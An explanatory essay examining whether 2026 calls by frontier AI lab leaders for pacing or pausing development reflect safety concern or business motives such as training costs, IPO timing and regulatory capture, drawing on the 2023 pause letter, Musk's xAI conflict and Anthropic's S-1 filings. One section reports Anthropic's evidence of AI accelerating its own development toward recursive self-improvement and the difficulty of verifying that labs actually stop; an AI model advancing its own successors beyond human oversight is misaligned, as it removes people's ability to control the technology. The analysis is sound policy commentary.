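# Business motives behind AI companies' calls for a slowdown: training costs, market catch-up and regulatory timing

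## What a slowdown means, and the business motives alleged

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. The appeal that drew the most attention came on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the labs, including Anthropic, to improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, endorsed it within hours, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that OpenAI would take similar steps, according to *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

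The same companies spend very large sums to be first. Anthropic's bill for compute and the infrastructure around it came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by the Epoch AI researcher You. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that labs use to train and run models. Anthropic's plans also seem at odds with the essay by its chief executive, Amodei. His first reason for slowing down was that AI had begun to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Six weeks later Anthropic published its S-1, the US regulatory filing a company makes before selling shares to the public. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as presenting recursive self-improvement as the core of the business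 plan, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it.

Skeptics think the companies' finances explain the call for a slowdown better than the essay does. David Sacks, who chairs the White House's council of science and technology advisers, said nobody should pretend the motive is altruistic. He argued that if the companies think superintelligence is dangerous, they can agree among themselves not to build it. The Korean reporter 정 (2026) quotes Sacks in *'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들* and lists the suspected interests: the cost of training, the stock-market listings and control over the rules. Judging any of these requires a rough understanding of how a lab gets and spends its money.

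### How a frontier lab earns and spends

A lab pays for a model long before it earns anything from it. The training cost covers the compute, data and staff that go into a new model, including failed and experimental runs. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a survey of the industry in the second quarter of 2026, called a cutting-edge model "a multi-billion-dollar proposition" and counted five companies that had been able to spend that much. It judged that three of the five had little to show for it.

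Income comes later, from inference, which means running the finished model to answer users. Each answer also uses compute. In an interview quoted by Research & Development World, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, described "a really big upfront cost" both to train the models and to serve them. Some users pay a flat monthly subscription, but businesses that pay by usage provided roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Many of these businesses can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

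Anthropic mostly rents its chips from cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft under contracts that run for years, and it owes much of the money however little its customers use. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future business with Anthropic. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the amended filing that Anthropic's own purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, had reached about $895 billion by early November. Those commitments stretch over about two decades, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but Anthropic clearly bears a risk if demand falls short. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, thinks that Anthropic's annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its promised spending,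 and that the company could struggle if demand for its products is close to saturation.

Labs spend money before they earn it, and outside investors cover the shortfall, which varies a good deal between labs. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were about two and a half times its revenue, according to accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron published and *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which both supplies OpenAI and owns part of it. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and a modest operating loss in the third. By Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of that money.

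Investors want growth, but at Anthropic they cannot simply vote for it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust with no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board. So if Anthropic acts to please the stock market, its founders have chosen to do so.

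Slower training would affect each of these flows differently. The training bill would fall, but the savings would be limited because a lab cannot return compute it has already contracted for. It can stop renting extra short-term capacity and sign fewer new contracts. Anthropic had $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, at prices well above those of its long contracts. Rijo quotes the company citing this short-term compute as one of the two main causes of its loss.

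Chips that are not training a model can often serve customers instead. This brings in more money only when customers are waiting for capacity, as they were in 2026. Sevilla (2026) estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for inference was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A lab short of capacity could therefore slow its training and take in more money while paying the same cloud bill.

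The risk for a lab that slows down is lost sales. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Customers move to the newest model quickly, so a lab that stopped producing new ones while its rivals carried on would probably lose business. But the figure doesn't show what customers would do if no lab had a newer model to offer, and they might well keep buying the old one. Slowing down therefore looks expensive for a lab that does it alone, but could be profitable if its competitors slow down too.

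### Pause, pacing, delayed release and ban

People use "slowdown" for at least four different things, and the differences matter for the money as well as for safety.

A pause is a halt to training models beyond a stated level, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Labs would go on selling and running their existing models. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) wants something similar soon. The proposal is to stop AI research and development, use the halt to show China that the United States is serious, and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China races regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

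In September, the lab heads asked for pacing, which slows the rate at which models become more capable without halting training. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it. The follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), goes further and rejects "stopping or pausing" AI as infeasible and undesirable. *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin's commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a non-commercial reason for this preference, a fatalistic view in the industry that somebody will invent the technology sooner or later, so an indefinite pause is impractical and the most anyone can do is slow development somewhat while safeguards are put in place.

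People often confuse "slowdown" with "pause". Three days after the September essay, EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* reprinted a commentary with a headline about whether this was "a safety pause or a strategic retreat", although Amodei had not proposed a pause.

Another kind of slowdown is a delayed release, in which a lab fully or partly withholds a trained model from customers. In spring 2026 Anthropic kept its strongest model, Mythos, for its own engineers and for some cybersecurity work. Research inside the lab need not slow down, and may speed up, because the lab has a tool that its competitors lack. A lab that wanted to save money would be unlikely to choose this kind of slowdown, since it has already paid for the training and would be delaying the revenue.

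A ban forbids some class of models by law, with no end date and, unlike a pause, no promise that training will resume. A government could in principle turn a pause into a ban by renewing it forever, which is one reason to read the conditions for ending a pause as closely as those for starting it.

Some recent measures fall between these types. Anthropic has begun testing a 14-day wait between the end of a new frontier model's training and its use in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). The wait is a form of pacing. It does not restrict sales or directly restrict the training of the next model, and it probably would not save much money.

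### Four readings of the same proposals

The safety explanation, which is roughly the one the labs give, is that a lab calls for a slowdown mainly because it believes the technology is dangerous. The slowdown gives it time to study and safeguard its models, because its rivals agree not to overtake it during that time.

The cost explanation is that a lab wants a slowdown because training the next models costs more than it can comfortably pay. If everyone slows, the lab spends less on training while its existing products keep earning money, and cloud providers and chip makers lose sales. 정 makes this argument and adds that better margins are especially welcome just before a stock market listing. Hutcheson (2026) raises a serious objection in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concluding from Anthropic's building programme that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth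 of frontier compute.

The market catch-up explanation is that a lab may want a slowdown to give customers time to adopt existing capabilities. Existing models can do far more than most customers use them for, a gap called capability overhang. As customers caught up, they would buy more of a product the lab has already paid to develop.

The regulatory-timing explanation is that a lab calls for a slowdown when doing so benefits its business. The lab may want to shape, delay or pre-empt rules, so that lawmakers adopt standards it already meets but smaller competitors cannot afford to meet. Or it may time the call to suit a stock-market listing and gain from the people who buy its shares. Critics who speak of regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the regulated companies instead of the public, usually have the first motive in mind.

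More than one of these readings can be true. An executive can fear the technology and also welcome lower costs, and executives at the same company may have different motives. Motives may also differ between companies. One online commenter quoted by InfoQ accused Anthropic of angling for a bank-style federal charter and OpenAI of begging for a freeze before its cash ran out. The accusation came without evidence, but it illustrates how the labs may not share a single motive.

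Several of the readings also predict the same behaviour. Martin describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would do better if both held back. A lab in that position will ask for a joint slowdown and be reluctant to go first, whether it is worried about catastrophe or about training costs. So the fact that a lab wants its competitors to slow down too, which skeptics often bring up, does little by itself to show whether its motive is safety or cost.

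### Two kinds of catching up

Writers on this subject use "catch-up" for two processes that benefit different companies. In the market catch-up explanation, customers catch up with the models. Any lab already selling a strong product can profit from that, and the leader probably profits most.

A slowdown can also let rivals catch up, which helps whoever is behind and hurts the leader. In the second quarter of 2026, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* judged OpenAI and Anthropic too close to call, with xAI so far back that it was handing one of its giant data centres over to Anthropic. A catch-up motive would therefore fit Musk's endorsement of the September essay better than it fits the essay itself. The same survey put Chinese labs around eight months behind and judged them reliant enough on American models to slow down if the Americans did, whereas 정 describes DeepSeek and Alibaba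 as closing in fast and treats this as a limit on how far American labs can slow down.

### Motive, merit and the proposals in order

A lab's motive for proposing a slowdown doesn't determine whether the slowdown is wise. A lab that cared only about its profit margins could still propose a waiting period that lowers the risk of an accident, and sincere worry doesn't guarantee a useful proposal. Motive matters most where outsiders have to take the lab's word for something, such as how dangerous its unreleased models are.

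The proposals at issue, with their dates, are these:

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking all labs to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- June 2026: Anthropic publishes "When AI Builds Itself", which asks for "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, three days after confidentially filing a draft S-1, as *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out.
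- July 2026: employees of frontier labs publish an open letter, to which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, links the question of what it means to "pace the frontier".
- Summer 2026: the companies put forward proposals for regulation, among them the essay by Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.
- August–September 2026: OpenAI turns towards a slower pace, and Altman says that safety concerns will delay its listing.
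- September 2026: Amodei publishes the first pacing essay, with a three-step plan that runs from outside evaluators inside each lab to coordination between governments.
- November–December 2026: OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a common yardstick for AI capability, and Amodei's second essay calls for a legal speed limit and, as Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports, discloses a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining Anthropic's next model.

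## The 2023 pause letter and the charge that rivals wanted time to catch up

The first proposal on that list came from outside the leading labs it targeted. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer. If the labs could not arrange that quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit.

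The Future of Life Institute wrote in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would leave existing products and most AI research alone and would affect "a very small pool of actors". It suggested setting the threshold by the amount of computation in a training run. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, so outsiders couldn't have said exactly where that threshold fell.

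Shortly before the letter, OpenAI had written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grew. The institute quoted the passage, replied that the point had arrived, and asked developers to stop the largest training runs entirely, which went further than the pacing OpenAI had described.

The letter also promised a long "AI summer", in which people would benefit from existing models while society adapted. In 2026 skeptics treated much the same prospect as a commercial motive for calling for a slowdown, but the institute that published the letter had no models to sell.

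### Who signed, and how the labs answered

The letter had more than 1,100 signatories when the news broke on 29 March (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*), and the count eventually passed 31,000. A few early names were false because the text leaked before the institute was ready to check signatures.

Most of the prominent signatories were academics. They included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The Future of Life Institute also listed three researchers at DeepMind, one of the labs it was asking to pause. Only a few prominent signatories ran companies that might compete with OpenAI, including Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Elon Musk.

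The institute's staff, not Musk, drafted the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. But the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, which also reported objections from four experts whose work the letter cited.

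Altman responded to the letter at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April. Business Insider reported that he agreed with parts of it but thought it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He said OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4's safety before releasing it, and that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time.

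Other objections questioned whether a pause could work. *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reports several of them. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, called it a collective action problem, meaning that no company would stop unless the others did. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who left Google that spring to warn about AI, thought the research would just happen in China. Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI startup Cohere, thought the pause was impossible to implement.

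### The rival catch-up motive

The suspicion about motives came from the limit the institute chose. A ban on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have stopped companies already at that level from advancing, while those below it could have kept training until they reached it. The leader's advantage would therefore have shrunk even if every company had complied.

The institute discussed only whether other countries would catch up, and argued that six months was too short for them to do so. That argument also applies, at least in part, to companies. Altman's remark about GPT-5 weakens the charge too. If OpenAI had no larger training run planned for those months, it would have lost little from a pause, and its rivals would have been catching up anyway.

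Pichai and Gomez both rejected the idea of a pause, although OpenAI's competitors should have been the keenest to sign the letter if a wish to catch up had driven support for it. Google was then chasing ChatGPT, and Cohere was a much smaller company selling language models. The two men may have doubted that anyone would comply, or Google may have been so near GPT-4's level that the pause would have restricted it too. Competitors with an interest in a pause did not reliably support one, and the motive barely applies to the professors, who made up most of the prominent signatories. It has to be judged person by person, and Musk is the most obvious person to consider.

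### Musk and xAI

Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, publicly disowned it in February 2023 after Microsoft invested billions more (Beltran, *xAI org chart*, 2023). Reuters' *Elon Musk recruits team to develop OpenAI's ChatGPT rival* (2023), citing The Information, reported that by the end of that month he was approaching researchers about a new lab to compete with ChatGPT. On 9 March he founded X.AI Corporation in Nevada. The filing became public only in mid-April, when Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company* (2023) reported that he had also bought thousands of expensive processors.

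Elon Musk signed the letter before he presented xAI to the public in July 2023. The company released its first model, Grok, in November and later acquired enough chips to fill giant data centres.

Accounts differ on whether Musk signed the letter before or after he incorporated xAI. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, live coverage of the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reports that he signed shortly before. But the Nevada filing is dated 9 March, and the letter's footnotes cite a news story of 16 March, so the finished text cannot have existed when the company was incorporated.

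When Musk signed the letter, he already had a company that would benefit if OpenAI paused, and the public did not know about it. Asked at the trial by OpenAI's lawyer why he had not disclosed this, Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had already made a similar point to his lawyers, telling them that despite the risks he described, Musk was building a company "in the exact same space", as Fortune (2026) reported. The trial did not settle whether he had a business motive for signing. Gonzalez Rogers barred the parties from arguing about AI's dangers to humanity, and the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

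Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, made this charge to the press when xAI launched. Fortune (2023) reported that he looked "a little bit askance" at somebody signing a call for a six-month pause while trying to speed up their own effort. Hoffman was hardly neutral, having sat on OpenAI's board and co-founded Inflection AI, another competitor.

The dates show that Musk had an undisclosed conflict of interest, but not why he signed. Someone who fears that a careless company will build a dangerous technology first might start a rival for that reason. Musk also didn't break the letter's terms by hiring researchers and buying chips, since his company had no model and could not yet train one beyond GPT-4. This weakens the charge of hypocrisy but strengthens the charge of self-interest, because the pause would have barely affected his own project.

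Musk probably did not expect to gain much from the pause. Six months from late March would have ended in late September, before xAI had anything to sell. He also said in June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted his view on record. If that is true, he can't have been relying on the extra time. But he also gave up nothing by signing a letter he expected to have no effect, so his signature is poor evidence of sincere alarm too.

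### The charge against the leaders

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) reported that the signatories included Altman and many other leading figures who had not signed the March letter. Critics then began to suspect the leading companies, which would lose from a halt but might gain from regulatory capture.

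Altman rejected the pause and signed the May warning, which fits that interest. His choices fit his stated opinion equally well, since he had said in April that he shared some of the letter's concerns but thought it was badly aimed. The warning also proposed no rules, so his signature alone is not enough to support the charge.

In October, Andrew Ng wrote in his newsletter, The Batch (2023), that lobbyists for large companies were telling policymakers that AI was dangerous enough to require licences for large models. Ng had co-founded the research group Google Brain and had taught Altman. He added that some of those companies would prefer not to compete with open source. Licences would especially burden open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Ng accepted that many worried people were sincere, but he thought that others had money at stake, including individuals who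 earn speaking fees and nonprofits that raise funds.

He was blunter with the Australian Financial Review. He told the paper that large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" and that lobbyists had used that fear as a weapon, as quoted in Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023).

In a post quoted by Futurism, Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He predicted that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI. But when Ng's interview led to talk of companies "lying" about the risk, LeCun said that he had not used the word and that some of the leaders were "genuinely worried", according to VentureBeat. He thought they were wrong, and that a superiority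 complex had persuaded them that only they could be trusted with the technology.

Hassabis denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. He told CNBC that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had said, as reported in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*. He distinguished three risks: present harms such as misinformation, deliberate misuse, and the longer-term problem of keeping very capable systems under control. He wanted to discuss regulation well before the third arose. This is a reasonable case for starting early, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the resulting rules might shut out open models.

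Musk's reply was relevant to that complaint. He said the risk came from giant computing clusters, not from a startup in a garage, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). A rule confined to such clusters would spare most small developers, but not necessarily Meta, which trained large models and published them.

Hinton offered himself as a counterexample, since he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. LeCun answered that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research. If people with nothing to gain share the fear, as his answer concedes, lobbyists can't simply have invented it, though they can still use it.

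The accusers also had commercial interests. Meta was one of the largest companies releasing its models openly and would have suffered under the rules LeCun opposed, while Ng's AI Fund invested in AI companies. In December, The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023) described technology leaders as divided over what the rules should be and lobbying hard for versions that suited them. Because both sides had commercial interests, an outsider can't use those interests to judge which side was right about extinction. Ng and LeCun's warning about what licences would do to open models was stronger, because people could check it without knowing anyone's motives.

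### The cost of GPT-4, and what followed

Cost played little part in these arguments, although the sums were already large for the time. The cloud provider Lambda estimated that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would have cost about $4.6 million to train (cited in Fortune, 2024). When asked at the April event at MIT whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million, Altman said it had cost more, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. It isn't clear whether his answer included salaries and failed experiments, so "more than $100 million" is a rough baseline for later growth. That August, Amodei was already forecasting models that would cost $1 billion and then $10 billion.

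An early form of the cost explanation surfaced at that event. Altman said that the era of ever-larger models was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. Fortune (2023) cited expense as a likely reason. But Altman wanted the models' capabilities to keep increasing rapidly.

No lab paused. Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, the institute's president and the letter's organiser, told The Guardian (2023) that the companies were in a "race to the bottom" that kept their executives from stopping. Like Musk, he had not expected the letter to halt work on models beyond GPT-4. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday, but Amodei still maintained in 2026 that a pause had made little sense in 2023.

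## Anthropic's June 2026 call for a slowdown and its stock-market listing

Three years after the pause letter, Anthropic, one of the labs it addressed, asked for a way to slow down. Its essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark, appeared on 4 June 2026. They argued that AI was already speeding up AI development and that, if this continued, it might end in full recursive self-improvement, with no human help. They wrote that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

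Anthropic had applied to list its shares three days earlier, and critics soon put the two events together.

### The evidence for acceleration

Favaro and Clark began with public tests. One common measure of AI progress is how long a person would need to do the tasks a model can finish on its own. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take people about four minutes. Two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks, and the time for task length to double had fallen from seven months to about four.

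According to new internal figures from Anthropic, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Anthropic's strongest model as without AI. Favaro and Clark thought the real figure was somewhat lower.

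Two experiments tested work closer to research itself. In the first, Claude had to make code for training a small AI model run faster while still passing every correctness check. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In the second, a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size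 models.

The evidence is weakest on judgement about what to try next, which a self-improving system would need most. Anthropic's researchers picked 129 moments when a colleague had chosen badly, showed the model the work up to that point and asked what it would do. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, compared the answers. It preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

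Outsiders could check very little of this until the autumn, when the independent evaluator METR published an estimate of Anthropic's acceleration based on internal data. Still, a company writing only to impress investors would have had little reason to publish the 20% figure.

### What Anthropic asked for

Favaro and Clark wanted the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that safety research and institutions could keep up. The next day Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause", which went further than the essay. Favaro and Clark thought an effective slowdown would probably be good, but that a badly designed one could leave everyone less safe by letting the least cautious developers catch up.

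Anthropic expected that it would slow or pause if systems existed to verify a slowdown and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded labs in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and the agreement would have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. The authors admitted that this would be hard. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and whoever kept training in secret could take the lead. Earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build, and the authors did not think the world had that long.

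They also wrote that Anthropic could immediately stop on its own, but that this would mostly change which company was in front. They promised to research verification and organise talks with policymakers and other labs, and Anthropic planned to brief lawmakers in the following months, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*.

### The commercial calendar

The essay came out in the middle of a busy year for the company's finances:

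- Late May 2026: Anthropic closed a $65 billion funding round that valued it at about $965 billion. Particle News reported that its annualised revenue had grown from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion.
- 1 June: Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft S-1. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said this gave it "the option to go public" once the regulator had finished its review.
- 4 June: The essay appeared. On the same day Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said that training models was extremely capital-intensive.
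- About 9 June: Anthropic released new models.
- 26 October: The S-1 became public.
- 10 November: Anthropic began presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic (2026) expected to price 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each.
- 19 November: Trading began on the Nasdaq exchange.

Anthropic was also renting large amounts of computing power. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which pieced together the company's finances while the draft filing was still secret, listed a commitment of more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud business, a reported $1.25 billion a month for compute from xAI, and a reported lease of about $36 billion of chips that would stay off Anthropic's balance sheet. A filing by SpaceX, xAI's owner, disclosed the xAI contract.

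A company that expected to slow down soon would be unlikely to sign such contracts for training alone, but Anthropic also needed the chips to serve customers. It had also said that it would slow down only if others did, and it had no reason to expect them to that summer.

### What the critics argued

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, argued that Anthropic gave up nothing by making the request because nobody was going to grant it. The terms of the essay support this. The offer depended on verification systems that did not exist, so it committed the company to nothing in June, and releasing new models five days later did not break it. Such an offer can still be sincere, but a lab that meant it would also spend money to make the condition achievable, and research and meetings cost very little compared with a training run. By October Anthropic had gone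 slightly further. Mowshowitz read the S-1 as saying that the company would accept outside evaluators even if its competitors did not, but that the rest of the pacing plan had to apply to the whole industry.

The economist Luis Garicano pointed out that open-weight models threaten the labs' margins. When customers can get a nearly equivalent model for the price of running it, a lab has to cut its prices or train something better. A slowdown would relieve that pressure if it bound every developer, but would increase it if it bound only the leading American labs, because the open-weight models would catch up. Anthropic insisted on including foreign developers, as a company protecting its margins would. But a company concerned about safety would do the same, since a dangerous model is just as dangerous when someone else develops it.

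David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. The June essay offers little support for the charge, because Favaro and Clark proposed no licences and no law. The charge depends mostly on what Anthropic asked lawmakers for later. The company was also badly placed to capture its regulators. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and the company was still fighting that designation in court in October. Sacks worked for the other side in this dispute, which is a reason to check his claim against the record, though not to dismiss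 it.

A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai focused on the timing. No one disputes the dates, but they suggest a motive only if the essay could have helped the listing.

### Whether a warning helps to sell shares

The essay could have helped the listing because a warning that a product may become dangerous also advertises its power. Nearly every figure that Favaro and Clark used to justify concern could also have been used in a sales presentation. US securities rules restrict how a company may promote an offering once it has filed, and Anthropic's announcement of 1 June gave little more than basic facts. Potential investors could learn much more from an essay about the future of AI. The essay also seemed at odds with the filing. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* described the filing as a document that "prices the assumption that the machine never stops," whereas Favaro and Clark asked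 for a way to stop AI development.

But early June was a strange time to try to raise the share price, because the funding round had just closed and the public could not buy shares for another five and a half months. A date just before the May round or the November sale would have worked better. (Amodei's first pacing essay, in September, came much closer to the sale.) Anthropic had also already raised the subject. On 7 May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported Clark's prediction of a better than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, along with a research agenda in which the Anthropic Institute described early signs of the same trend. The essay looks like the next publication in that programme. Commercial timing is still possible, since lawyers and bankers need months to prepare an S-1 and Clark may well have known in May that a filing was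 close.

A warning could also put investors off. People who buy shares in a fast-growing company are paying for growth, which a pause would interrupt. Before the S-1 became public, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to check whether stronger safeguards "could ever slow product releases" or limit what the company earns from its best models. The analysts also noted that safety is central to Anthropic's brand, and businesses may prefer a supplier they trust. So a reputation for caution may help sales even if a slowdown would hurt them. A company that offered to slow down on conditions that nobody can yet meet would gain that reputation without having to slow down.

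Share prices can't show whether the warnings helped, because Anthropic had no public share price in June, and by November its shares were moving with the rest of the AI market. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, reported during a sell-off in AI stocks that the top of the price range was well below the $2 trillion valuation some people had suggested weeks before. But demand was strong, and Anthropic sold the shares at $83, above the range, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

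The share price has swung widely since. The shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They lost more than 10% on the second day. On the morning of 24 November they were trading below $83, while two other AI companies, CoreWeave and Nebius, fell by 8% (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). On 4 December they reached a record of $124.17, then dropped to $114.44 within the first twenty minutes of trading, according to a Chinese market bulletin (每日经济新闻, 2026, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*).

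At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, roughly 50% more than in May. Half a year of warnings did not scare investors away, but nobody can tell from these figures whether the warnings attracted any, because revenue was also growing very fast.

According to Parekh, companies in the AI chip supply chain agreed to invest $26 billion alongside the offering. These companies earn money when labs buy more computing power, so they presumably did not expect Anthropic to cut back much. Existing shareholders, meanwhile, planned to sell about 24 million of the 825 million shares, or less than 3%, so the listing did little to turn their holdings into cash right away. Founders and employees could still gain a great deal from selling later.

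### What Anthropic told investors

Readers can use Anthropic's S-1 to check whether money was tight. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $16.3 billion of revenue and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. The loss had almost nothing to do with training models. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares. As the company's value rose, it had to record those notes as a larger liability, though no cash left the company. Its cash flow over the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion.

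By then, revenue had also overtaken the cost of compute, Parekh found. Revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, 45% more than in the second. Mowshowitz considered that growth disappointing by Anthropic's standards and blamed it partly on a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'. Bloomberg reported an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the quarter, whereas the amended filing in November showed an operating loss of $567 million. Both can be right, since an adjusted margin leaves out some costs.

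These accounts weaken the cost explanation for the June call. Daniela Amodei's remark about capital was accurate, but a company in that position can either cut its training or raise more capital, and Anthropic had just chosen to raise more. It had closed one enormous round and applied for an even larger sale of shares. By the second day of trading, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) reported a total far larger than the May round. The cost and listing motives therefore conflict, because if the listing was going to pay for the next models, Anthropic had less need of a slowdown to save money and more reason to persuade investors that it would keep growing.

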